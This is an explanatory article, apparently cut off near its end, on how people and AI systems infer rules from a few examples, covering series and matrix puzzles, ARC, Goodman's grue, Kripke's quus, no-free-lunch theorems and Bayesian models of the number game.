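# Inferring a rule from a few examples: how people and learning systems fill blanks and extrapolate

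## The problem and the puzzles used to study it

Inferring a rule from a few examples is a form of inductive reasoning. A person or machine sees a handful of cases, guesses what connects them, and applies that guess to a new case. Psychologists have studied this ability for most of a century, largely with short puzzles, and AI researchers have since used those puzzles, or new ones modeled on them, to test machines.

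A series such as 2, 4, 6 can be made into a puzzle in two ways. The solver can continue it, where the expected answer is 8, or fill a gap in it, as in 2, __, 6. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the errors that AI text systems make, gives an example of each: finding the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 and finding the number missing from 1, 3, 5, __, 9. A continuation has to fit only the numbers before it, but a number that fills a gap must also fit those after it. In the survey's second example, 7 fits because it is two more than 5 and two less than 9.

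An *observation*, or example, is one case the learner sees before answering, such as a single number in the series. A *rule* is a description that fits the observations and also determines the cases not shown. "Start at 2 and keep adding 2" is a rule for 2, 4, 6 because it determines every later number. The list "2, then 4, then 6" also fits, but it is not a rule because it does not determine what comes next. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule the learner is considering. Many rules fit 2, 4, 6, and a learner may consider several at once.

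Convention partly determines which answer counts as right. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*, a paper on number series, says that the answer to an IQ-test item is unique because no other number earns points. Test manuals tell people to find the number that "fits the pattern", and usually explain the phrase with examples instead of defining it.

### Series

Letter series work like number series, with the alphabet in place of counting, and they often hide more structure. Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino (1976), in *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory*, taught schoolchildren parts of a solving procedure that the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky and Herbert Simon had written as a computer program. One of their series runs

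m a b m b c m c d m __ __ __ __

The solver first looks for relations between letters: the same letter, the next letter of the alphabet, or the previous one. In this series, m recurs and the other letters move forward through the alphabet. The solver then looks for the period, the regular interval at which a relation repeats or breaks. The period here is three, which divides the series into mab, mbc, mcd and an unfinished group starting with m. The solver combines these two findings into a rule for every position: each group starts with m, and its second and third letters each move one letter forward from the group before. Finally, in the step Kotovsky and Simon call extrapolation, the solver holds the rule in memory and uses it to continue the series with d, e, m, e.

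Series used to test machines can have blanks in the middle. *CogScale* (2026), a set of tests for systems that process sequences, repeats a motif and hides some of its values. For example, in 3 7 1 4 3 __ 1 4 3 7 __ 4, the motif is 3 7 1 4 and the missing numbers are 7 and 1. A longer motif, a longer sequence or a larger set of symbols makes the test harder.

Peter Wason, a psychologist in London, used 2, 4, 6 for a different task. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), he told students that these numbers conformed to a simple rule about the relation between any three numbers. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", and the students had to discover it by writing down further sets of three, with their reasons for choosing each one. The experimenter told them after each set whether it conformed, and they announced the rule when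 they felt highly confident. Each triple in this task is a single observation with no blank to fill, and the learner chooses every triple after the first.

### Figure matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, arranges the observations in two dimensions. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical item as a three-by-three array of panels showing basic shapes, with the last panel missing and several candidates to choose from.

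Suppose the top row shows one, two and three circles, and the middle row shows one, two and three squares. The bottom row shows one triangle, two triangles and a blank. Along each row, the number grows by one while the shape stays the same. Down each column, the shape changes while the number stays the same. Both patterns lead to three triangles. A solver who noticed only the number pattern could wrongly choose three squares, which has the right number but the wrong shape.

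Matrix puzzles can use digits instead of figures, which makes them easy to give to a system that reads text. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used digit matrices in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one variant they replaced the digits with other symbols. In another they put the blank at a random position instead of always at the bottom right, so the solver may have to fill a gap inside the pattern rather than complete its end.

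### Letter-string analogies

If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to, "in the same way"? The usual answer is ijl. Hofstadter and Mitchell, in a chapter titled *The Copycat Project* after their program for solving such puzzles, set out the rule behind this answer and behind its rivals:

- ijl: replace the rightmost letter with the next letter of the alphabet.
- ijd: replace the rightmost letter with d.
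- ijk: replace every c with d. The string has no c, so nothing changes.
- abd: replace the whole string with abd.

All four rules fit the single example, abc changing to abd. So Lewis and Mitchell hold that such a puzzle has no single correct answer, although people generally agree on one.

The puzzles date from *The Copycat Project*, an earlier memo by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1984). He defined a rule as a description of the visible change that one can "export" to other strings and use to justify an answer. He showed the change without describing it, because saying "the C becomes a D" would already tell the solver how to see it. He also pointed out that competing rules can give the same answer. "Change every C to D" and "change any letter just after a B to D" both turn ABC into ABD, and both leave PQRS unchanged. Given XCT, however, the first rule produces XDT and the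 second changes nothing.

Sometimes a rule has to be adapted to fit a new case. For example, if aabc changes to aabd, what should ijkk change to? Replacing the rightmost letter with the next letter of the alphabet gives ijkl, but this ignores the doubled k. Most people find it more natural to treat kk as a unit and answer ijll. A solver who also notices the doubled a may match aa with kk and so read the second string backwards. Then c corresponds to i, and "next letter" becomes "previous letter", which gives hjkk.

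### Syllable patterns

Suppose a listener hears "ga ti ga" and then "li na li", and has to complete "wo fe __". The answer is "wo", because in both examples the first syllable returns in third place. The rule is ABA, where A and B are variables that any syllable can fill. Neither "wo" nor "fe" appeared in the examples, so remembering which syllables went together doesn't help.

Developmental psychologists introduced this format at the end of the 1990s for infants, who cannot follow instructions or fill in a blank. The experimenters instead play complete triples, some that follow the pattern ("wo fe wo") and some that break it ("wo fe fe"), and measure how long the infant attends to each.

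### Grid tasks

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, asks for a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019); its later name is ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence". A task shows a few pairs of grids, each with an input and an output, and then a test input without its output. Each pair is one observation. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, from the foundation that now runs the benchmark, gives a very small specimen in which numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

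| | Input, top row / bottom row | Output, top row / bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Each input has one coloured cell, and every cell of its output has that colour. The answer is therefore a grid of four 8s, even though no example contains an 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right.

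Real tasks are larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and Chollet's original tasks had 3.3 example pairs on average. The solver must choose the output's height and width as well as the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Ahn and colleagues describe two tasks of moderate size. In one, the solver draws a blue outline around grey tiles. In the other, the rule contains a condition: any connected group of fewer than three tiles of one colour turns green, and larger groups stay as they are. ARC assumes only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and elementary geometry such as symmetry and containment.

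Solvers get more than one attempt because a few example pairs may not determine the rule. In the specimen above, a test input with both a 4 and an 8 would have no clear answer, since the examples never show which colour takes precedence. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, which he judged enough to allow for slight ambiguity and mistakes in entering the grid. The current rules allow two. When announcing the second version of the benchmark, ARC Prize (2025) explained that some tasks are openly ambiguous and need two guesses, and that the second attempt also guards against ambiguities and mistakes the designers overlooked.

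ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share this format, but the third version replaces the pairs with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and has to discover by acting how the game works and what counts as winning. This makes the format closer to Wason's task than to a printed series.

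### Where the puzzles came from

Figure matrices and letter series both began as intelligence tests. John Raven published his matrices in 1938, and Thurstone and Thurstone used letter series in their studies of intelligence in 1941. In 1963, Simon and Kotovsky took up letter series to write a program that solves them as people do. Wason's 1960 task imitated scientific inquiry on a small scale to test whether people look for evidence against their own hypotheses. Hofstadter chose letter strings after years of searching for the smallest domain in which one can still ask what makes an analogy good. In 2019, Chollet kept ARC close to the intelligence tests, but he gave every task its own rule and had most of the tasks made by hand so that developers could not prepare a system for them in advance.

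### How the machines learn

Most machines that now attempt these puzzles are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It takes numbers as input, combines them with its weights in layer after layer, and outputs other numbers. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are good.

A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show the procedure. Let it predict a number in the series 2, 4, 6 by multiplying the number's position by w, and let w start at 1. For position 3 it outputs 3, where the correct number is 6. The usual measure of error squares the difference:

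error = (3w − 6)² = 9

The slope of this error with respect to w is 2 × (3w − 6) × 3 = −18. It is negative, so raising w will reduce the error. The training program moves w against the slope by a small fraction of it, here 0.05:

new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−18) = 1.9

The output for position 3 is now 5.7. A second step brings w to 1.99 and the output to 5.97. This process is called gradient descent. A large network differs mainly in having up to billions of weights, all of which change slightly at every step. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the classical result of this training a static network, which keeps its weights fixed after training and applies them to any input. If training stopped here, the one-weight network would give 7.96 as the fourth number.

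A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. It can also take a grid task as input, because each row of a grid is a list of numbers.

A *reasoning model* is a language model further trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The practice grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users asked a model to produce such steps. The ARC Prize Foundation dates that technique to 2022. A reasoning model writes the steps without being asked. Developers typically train it by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer, which adjusts the model's weights to make similar steps more likely. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples. The steps can run very long. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC task, Google's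 Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

A trained model can use examples in two ways. Training examples make lasting changes to its weights. Examples in its input don't change the weights, so a language model that continues "2, 4, 6" with 8 can use those three numbers only while they remain in the text before it. Researchers call this second way *in-context learning*. *CogScale* tests a very simple form of it with a sequence whose second half repeats the first. After k q d z k q, the next letter is d. No fact about k or q stored in the weights would reveal that, so the model has to find what followed the same letters earlier in the input.

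*PotARCin* (2026), a study of ARC tasks, explains that "skill acquisition" in ARC means inferring the rule of one task from its few example pairs, not training over a long period.

*Test-time training* combines the two ways of learning. The solver briefly adjusts the weights of an already trained network using the example pairs from the puzzle it is trying to solve. Two or three pairs are too few for gradient descent, so the solver first makes more from them, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping their colours.

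## Why three observations never settle the rule

The rule "double the position" fits 2, 4, 6. So does every rule of the form

f(n) = 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

where n is a number's position in the series and c is any constant. At positions 1, 2 and 3 one of the brackets equals zero, so the added part vanishes and the result is 2, 4 or 6 whatever the value of c. At position 4 the brackets equal 3, 2 and 1, which gives f(4) = 8 + 6c. A solver who wants the next number to be x only has to set c to (x − 8)/6.

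| c | Positions 1 to 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 14 | 34 |
| −4/3 | 2, 4, 6 | 0 | −22 |
| 23/6 | 2, 4, 6 | 31 | 102 |

Each row counts as a rule because it also determines every later number. When many rules fit the same observations, this is called *underdetermination*.

A fourth observation does not settle the rule either. If the next number is 8, c must be 0, and every other rule in the family fails. But adding the factor (n − 4) gives a new family, 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which fits 2, 4, 6, 8 for every c and gives 10 + 24c as the fifth number. The same method works after any finite number of observations. ThatsMaths' *What's the Next Number?* (2022) describes the general version, which uses Lagrange polynomials, formulas that pass through any chosen set of points.

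Observations on both sides of a blank don't determine the missing number either. For 1, 3, 5, __, 9, the rule 2n − 1 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 5) fits all four given numbers for any c and gives 7 − 6c for the blank.

### Dividing a circle

These formulas look contrived, but a problem in plane geometry suggests that underdetermination matters outside such examples too. If we put points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line (a chord), and count the regions inside, one point gives 1 region, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. The obvious rule is that each new point doubles the count, but six points give at most 31 regions, not 32.

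The true rule is easy to derive. The undivided disc is one region. Each chord adds a region, and each place where two chords cross adds another, provided that no three chords cross at the same place. With n points there are n(n − 1)/2 chords. Any four points produce exactly one crossing inside the circle, so there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 crossings, and the number of regions is

R(n) = 1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

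Five points give 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 regions, and six give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. The gap from doubling then widens quickly, and ten points give 256 regions instead of 512.

The five counts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 all fit a simple doubling rule, but the rule was false, even though nobody had designed the series to mislead. Nothing in the numbers shows that the doubling will fail. Settling the rule requires knowing where the counts came from, and a person who uses that knowledge to derive the formula is no longer inferring anything from the five counts.

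### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the difficulty has nothing to do with numbers in particular. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) reconstructs, concerns the colour of emeralds:

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined before a certain time t is green.
2. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
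3. Every emerald examined before t is therefore grue as well as green.
4. A generalisation gains support from its instances. So the stones that support "all emeralds are green" also support "all emeralds are grue", and to the same degree.
5. An emerald that someone first examines after t is grue only if it is blue.
6. The same evidence therefore gives equal support to two predictions about the next such emerald, that it will be green and that it will be blue.

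No stone changes colour in this story. The word "grue" just groups green stones from one period with blue stones from another.

Goodman did not expect blue emeralds, but concluded that the fourth step is false as a general principle, because only some generalisations gain support from their instances. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that all the men there are third sons, even though the two inferences have the same form. It is hard to say what separates the good cases from the bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain Goodman's point in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Even a guarantee that past patterns will continue would not help much, because the past always contains several patterns that continue differently.

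Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap had proposed in 1947 that words suited to induction should not refer to particular times or places. In reply, Goodman invented a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. To explain "green" to people whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", an English speaker would have to say "grue if someone examines it before t, and bleen otherwise". In their language, the definition of "green" mentions a date. The two sets of definitions have the same form, so their form gives no reason to prefer either.

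We can use simplicity to choose between rules only after fixing the language in which we measure it. Among the rules 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), which all begin 2, 4, 6, the one with c = 0 is the shortest in school algebra. But suppose another notation has a single symbol, q(n), for the rule with c = 23/6. In that notation, the series 2, 4, 6, 31 has the short rule q(n), and the even numbers need the longer rule q(n) − (23/6)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3).

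Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. A word is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another word that covers the same things, in past predictions. "Green" has a long record of this kind and "grue" has almost none. When two conflicting hypotheses have done equally well on the evidence, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. Goodman called a hypothesis *projectible*, meaning fit to extend to new cases, if it meets these conditions:

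- some examined cases fit it and none contradict it;
- some cases remain unexamined;
- every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden by a better entrenched one.

If neither of two rivals is better entrenched, neither is projectible.

Entrenchment favours 8 over 31 as the next term after 2, 4, 6 because people have continued many series by equal steps and hardly any by adding multiples of 23/6. This plausibly explains how people choose, but it gives no assurance that they choose correctly. A community that had always spoken of grue and bleen would have entrenched those words, and by Goodman's test it would be right to predict blue emeralds. Goodman accepted that his solution described a practice without justifying it from outside. He thought David Hume had shown in the eighteenth century that no such justification exists, and that the remaining task was to state the rules people reason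 by and adjust them until they agree with considered judgement.

### Quus

With emeralds there is at least something to wait for: after t, someone will look at a new stone. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised a doubt that no later observation could remove. It concerns which rule a person has been following. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

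- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the person's earlier sums fit both functions. If the person meant quus, the answer that keeps faith with past usage is 5.

So far this resembles grue, but the sceptic concedes far more than Goodman does. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and allows the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. The challenge is to say which of those facts makes it true that the person meant plus. The record of past sums doesn't settle this, because it contains "only a finite number of examples", in Kripke's words, quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. A general instruction learnt at school doesn't settle it either, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same deviant way. The person's disposition to give sums as answers also fails, because some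 numbers are too large for anyone to add, and a variant of quus could differ from plus only for those numbers.

Kripke also rejects simplicity as an answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Simplicity may help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic claims that there is no fact for the hypotheses to be about.

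Doubt about which rule is true is a doubt about knowledge, because emeralds have a definite colour and the observer cannot yet tell which. Kripke's doubt about which rule someone followed is usually read as a doubt about whether there is anything to know, though the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg reads it, too, as a doubt about knowledge. Kripke called the sceptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable". In the solution he found in Wittgenstein, a community may say that a person means plus when the person's answers agree with its own in enough cases, without having to find a further fact inside that person's head.

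### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goodman and Kripke argued from examples, but David Wolpert proved a general result about every fixed *learning algorithm*, a procedure that takes a sample of labeled inputs and guesses a label for every possible input. The *target function* gives the correct label for each input. Wolpert counted errors only on inputs outside the sample, since a learner can memorize the labels in the sample. *Zero-one loss* assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a correct one.

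Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version of Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for two labels and a finite number of inputs. If all target functions are equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs it has not seen. This holds for any sample that leaves out at least one input. Wolpert's own version also covers labels that are partly random.

Their illustration uses bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Four target functions still fit, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. Compare a learner who expects more of the same with one who expects the opposite:

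| The two untried kinds | Error of "neither is tasty" | Error of "both are tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Six disappointing bowls have ruled out 252 of the 256 functions but give no information about the other two kinds. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes the general case using a prior, which is how plausible a learner considers each rule before seeing any observations. With n inputs and k labels, there are kⁿ functions. If a learner starts by giving them all the same probability, the kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions that remain after m observations are still equally probable.

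*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that, loosely speaking, any two algorithms each have the lower expected error on equally many targets. One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods by holding back some observations and seeing which method predicts them best. Over all targets, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts the held-back observations worst.

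In an earlier working paper, Wolpert noted that some algorithms do beat others under quadratic loss, which squares the size of the error. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and equally likely. A guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 1/2, while a guess of 1/2 always has a squared error of 1/4. Quadratic loss therefore rewards hedging, but the learner still has no information about which label is coming.

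Critics have mostly objected to the assumption that all target functions are equally likely. Under that assumption, the label of each unseen input is a fresh coin toss, so the observed examples give no information about it. Rao and colleagues, in a 1995 analysis that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, described such a world as one "in which learning is impossible". According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the theorem's practical relevance depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's preferences match them. The assumed world would also be strange, because data with even a modest pattern would almost never occur. The paper gives a bound showing that if all strings of binary labels of a given length are equally likely, at most one in 512 has a description ten or more symbols shorter than itself.

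Wolpert accepts that real problems are unevenly distributed, and says this is why some algorithms do better in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he relates an algorithm's success on new cases to how well it is "aligned" with the actual distribution of targets. His claim is about what anyone can justify without assumptions. Anyone who argues that learning will keep working because the world has been regular so far is assuming that unseen cases resemble the seen ones. He also argued that either of two algorithms could be favoured by changing how the targets are weighted, so anyone who relies on one of them must show that the true weighting suits it.

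Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same demand of Wolpert. They argue that assigning equal probabilities amounts to certainty that experience teaches nothing, so it is not a neutral starting point, and that Wolpert gives no good reason to do it. This objection succeeds against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but not against a weaker theorem that needs no probability distribution: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. For example, a method that continues 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32 is wrong if the numbers count the regions in the circle problem, and a method that continues it with 31 is wrong if they count bacteria in a population that doubles every hour.

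Every learner must therefore assume something beyond the observations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods do this explicitly, by taking a set of candidate rules as input along with the data. If the candidates for 2, 4, 6 are all the rules of the form an + b, the first two numbers are enough to fix a = 2 and b = 0, and the third serves as a check. But a person chose to consider only rules of that form, and no one can confirm from the numbers alone that the choice was right.

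### What produced the numbers, and what the puzzle-setter meant

A number puzzle combines the question of what process produced the numbers with the question of what rule the puzzle-setter had in mind. The answers can differ, as they do in the circle series. Someone counting regions should follow 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 31, but someone who sees those numbers in an intelligence test should answer 32, because that is almost certainly what the tester wants.

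A passage quoted on a University at Buffalo web page uses the series 1, 2, 3 to distinguish predicting a natural process from learning a human convention. If a natural process produces these numbers, the next ones might go back to 2 and 1, stay at 3, or continue with 5 and 8 as in the Fibonacci series, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Three numbers are far too few to tell which. When the task is to learn a human convention, the solver only has to predict what other people would predict.

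Guessing the rule a puzzle setter intended is a much easier problem. The solver and the setter have usually had similar schooling and find similar things natural, and the setter wants the puzzle to be solvable, so picks numbers that make the intended rule stand out. Entrenchment also helps here. That people have often continued series by equal steps is weak evidence about nature, but good evidence about what a test writer will have thought of.

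Some able people find IQ tests irritating because more than one rule can fit the same examples. In *my iq*, a mathematician's account of taking such a test, Khovanova (2008) considers the odd one out among cow, hen, pig and sheep. The standard answer is the hen, because it is the only bird. But the pig is the only one whose meat is not kosher, and "sheep" is the only word with five letters. Khovanova concludes that creative people get fewer points and that IQ tests reward a standard way of thinking. Her examples show that a defensible answer can lose marks, but they don't establish those broader conclusions.

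When a series item consists of bare numbers, "the right answer" seems to mean only the answer the setter had in mind. Any number can follow 2, 4, 6 under some rule, so only the scoring key makes 8 correct and 31 a mistake. The key also avoids Kripke's problem, because it has to contain only one number and nobody needs to ask what the setter meant for the thousandth term.

People who have never met agree on 8, and without that agreement the item would be useless as a test. Agreement can make the item fair to the people who take it, but it doesn't make the setter's expected answer true of anything outside the test. People agree just as readily on 32 for the circle series, though that is the wrong number of regions.

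The answer means more when the question specifies what determines it. If the question asks for the greatest number of regions made by joining six points on a circle with straight lines, geometry determines the answer, and an answer key with 32 is wrong. In Wason's 2, 4, 6 task, the experimenter's rule determines the answer, and the natural guess, "add two each time", is wrong.

In an ARC task, the designer's rule normally produces the hidden output grid. But two different rules can give the same answer, as with Hofstadter's letter strings, so a correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the designer's rule.

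## Simplicity and prior expectation: what makes one rule preferred

Many rules always fit the same observations, so a learner needs some way to rank them. One standard account ranks them by probability, and the other by how few symbols we need to write down the rule and then describe the observations using it. With a suitable prior, both accounts give the same ranking.

### Bayes' rule

Ranking by probability starts from the learner's prior for each hypothesis h, written P(h). The learner then asks how probable the observations X would be if h were true. Statisticians call this the *likelihood*, P(X | h). Bayes' rule combines the two:

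P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / P(X)

The result is the *posterior*, the plausibility of h after the observations. P(X) is the sum of P(X | h) × P(h) over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. P(X) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Their odds after the observations equal their odds before, multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

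For a series such as 2, 4, 6, the likelihood ratio between two rules is often 1, so the examples don't change their relative plausibility. Every rule of the form 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) produces 2, 4, 6 with certainty, so each has a likelihood of 1. Someone who found c = 0 a million times more plausible than c = 23/6 before seeing the series should still do so afterwards, because only the prior distinguishes the two rules. If a learner's prior treats all target functions alike, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, it has no basis for preferring one rule that fits the examples over another.

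### The number game

When two rules both fit the observations, the observations can still favour one if the rules cover different numbers of cases. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, studied this with a game in which a computer program accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The learner sees a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and judges which others the program would accept. The order of the examples doesn't matter.

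Suppose the examples are 2, 8 and 64. The rule "powers of two" covers six numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and "even" covers 50. If the program draws each example at random from the numbers it accepts, any particular example has a probability of 1/6 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second. For three examples the likelihood ratio is

(1/6)³ / (1/50)³ = (50/6)³ ≈ 579

in favour of "powers of two". This is the *size principle*: a rule that covers fewer cases gains more support from each example it fits. Three random even numbers could all happen to be powers of two, but it would be quite a coincidence.

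Now suppose the learner's prior favours "even" by ten to one, and that these are the only two candidates:

| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio for "powers of two" | Odds after including the prior | Probability that the program accepts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 to 1 for "even" | 0.91 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 1.2 to 1 for "even" | 0.55 |
| 2 | 69 | 6.9 to 1 for "powers of two" | 0.13 |
| 3 | 579 | 58 to 1 for "powers of two" | 0.02 |

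The last column shows that the learner can answer without picking a rule. "Even" accepts 10 and "powers of two" rejects it, so the probability that the program accepts 10 is the posterior of "even". With more candidates, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the rules that accept the number. Tenenbaum calls this hypothesis averaging.

The size principle would be useless without a prior, because it would always favor the rule that covers the examples and nothing more. Given 2, 8 and 64, "powers of two except 32" has a higher likelihood than "powers of two" because it covers five numbers instead of six. "2, 8, 64 and nothing else" covers only three, so its likelihood is (6/3)³ = 8 times that of "powers of two". People ignore such rules because they find them implausible from the start.

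The principle also depends on examples being drawn at random from the cases the rule covers. If the learner picks a number and the program only answers yes, as with the triples in Wason's task, that answer is certain under both rules and the ratio stays at 1.

### How well the model fits people

Eight people played Tenenbaum's version and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers. After the single example 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple mathematical rule, their ratings fell below one half for numbers more than about 2 or 3 outside the range of the examples.

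Tenenbaum's Bayesian model reproduces all these patterns with 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 are intervals such as "16 to 23" and 33 are mathematical rules such as "even" or "powers of two". Each group gets half of the prior probability, so a mathematical rule starts out about 150 times as plausible as the average interval. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one small rule is far more probable than the alternatives, and the predictions become all-or-none. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, many overlapping intervals of similar size remain plausible, and averaging over them makes the predictions fall off gradually.

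The full model explained 91% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle and 47% when it kept the size principle but always picked the smallest fitting rule instead of averaging. Tenenbaum found that the models ranked in the same order when people learned invented words from photographs. After seeing one toy animal called a "blicket", people extended the word in varying degrees to similar things, but after three dalmatians they mostly applied it only to dalmatians.

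A learner takes longer to settle on one rule when many others fit the examples almost as well. In earlier work, Tenenbaum applied the size principle to rectangles, such as the range of healthy cholesterol and insulin levels. Many rectangles of nearly equal size fit a handful of points, so a learner needs about 50 examples to settle on the smallest.

Tenenbaum tested only eight people, chose the hypotheses, and left two of the prior's settings free to adjust. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a much larger public dataset of 255 sets of one to four examples, with yes-or-no answers from at least nine people for each test number. They measured the distance between people's answers and those of a similar Bayesian model on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average distance was 0.36. It rose to 0.60 when they made the model pick the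 single most probable rule, so averaging over rules again mattered. Removing the size principle instead lowered the distance slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33. These results suggest that people consider several rules at once, but there is no sign in these data that they favour small rules as strongly as the size principle requires.

People may not treat a rule as all-or-none even when they know it well. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an experiment in which people who could explain the difference between odd and even numbers still called 798 "less even" than 400.

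### A language model in the number game

Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same 255 sets to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each set, they asked ten times about each number from 1 to 100 and told o1-mini to answer directly with yes or no. o1-mini's average distance from the Bayesian model was 0.56, compared with 0.36 for people.

The gap was widest for single examples. Given one number, such as 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a property with it, such as being a multiple of five. The model accepted almost nothing except the example itself. With four examples, the model came about as close to the Bayesian predictions as people did.

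"Only 15" is the answer that likelihood would give without a prior, because the example has a probability of 1 if the set contains just 15. A version of the Bayesian model with no prior, which picks the rule with the highest likelihood, was the best match for o1-mini (0.42) and the worst for people (0.66). Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that o1-mini may not consider several hypotheses at once.

The procedure may account for part of the difference. The human figure for each number averages over different people, who may have different rules in mind, while the model's figure averages over ten runs of one system. When a question allows only yes or no, "no" is also a defensible answer about any number that the single example doesn't clearly support. o1-mini is an old model as of December 2026, so its trouble with single examples may not carry over to current ones. Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o,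 DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, which are old too and generalised even less systematically.

### The shortest description

The *description length* of a rule is the number of symbols, usually bits (0s and 1s), needed in a fixed language to write down the rule and whatever it leaves unexplained. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the rule with the smallest description length.

In the number game, a rule doesn't specify which of the numbers it covers were given as examples, so identifying each example takes additional bits. Identifying one of 50 even numbers takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, and identifying one of six powers of two takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6. Stating the rule also takes bits. Suppose that in some language "even" takes 5 bits and "powers of two" takes 8.3. A rule that lists its members takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per member.

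| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the examples 2, 8, 64 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5.0 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| Powers of two | 8.3 | 7.8 | 16.1 |
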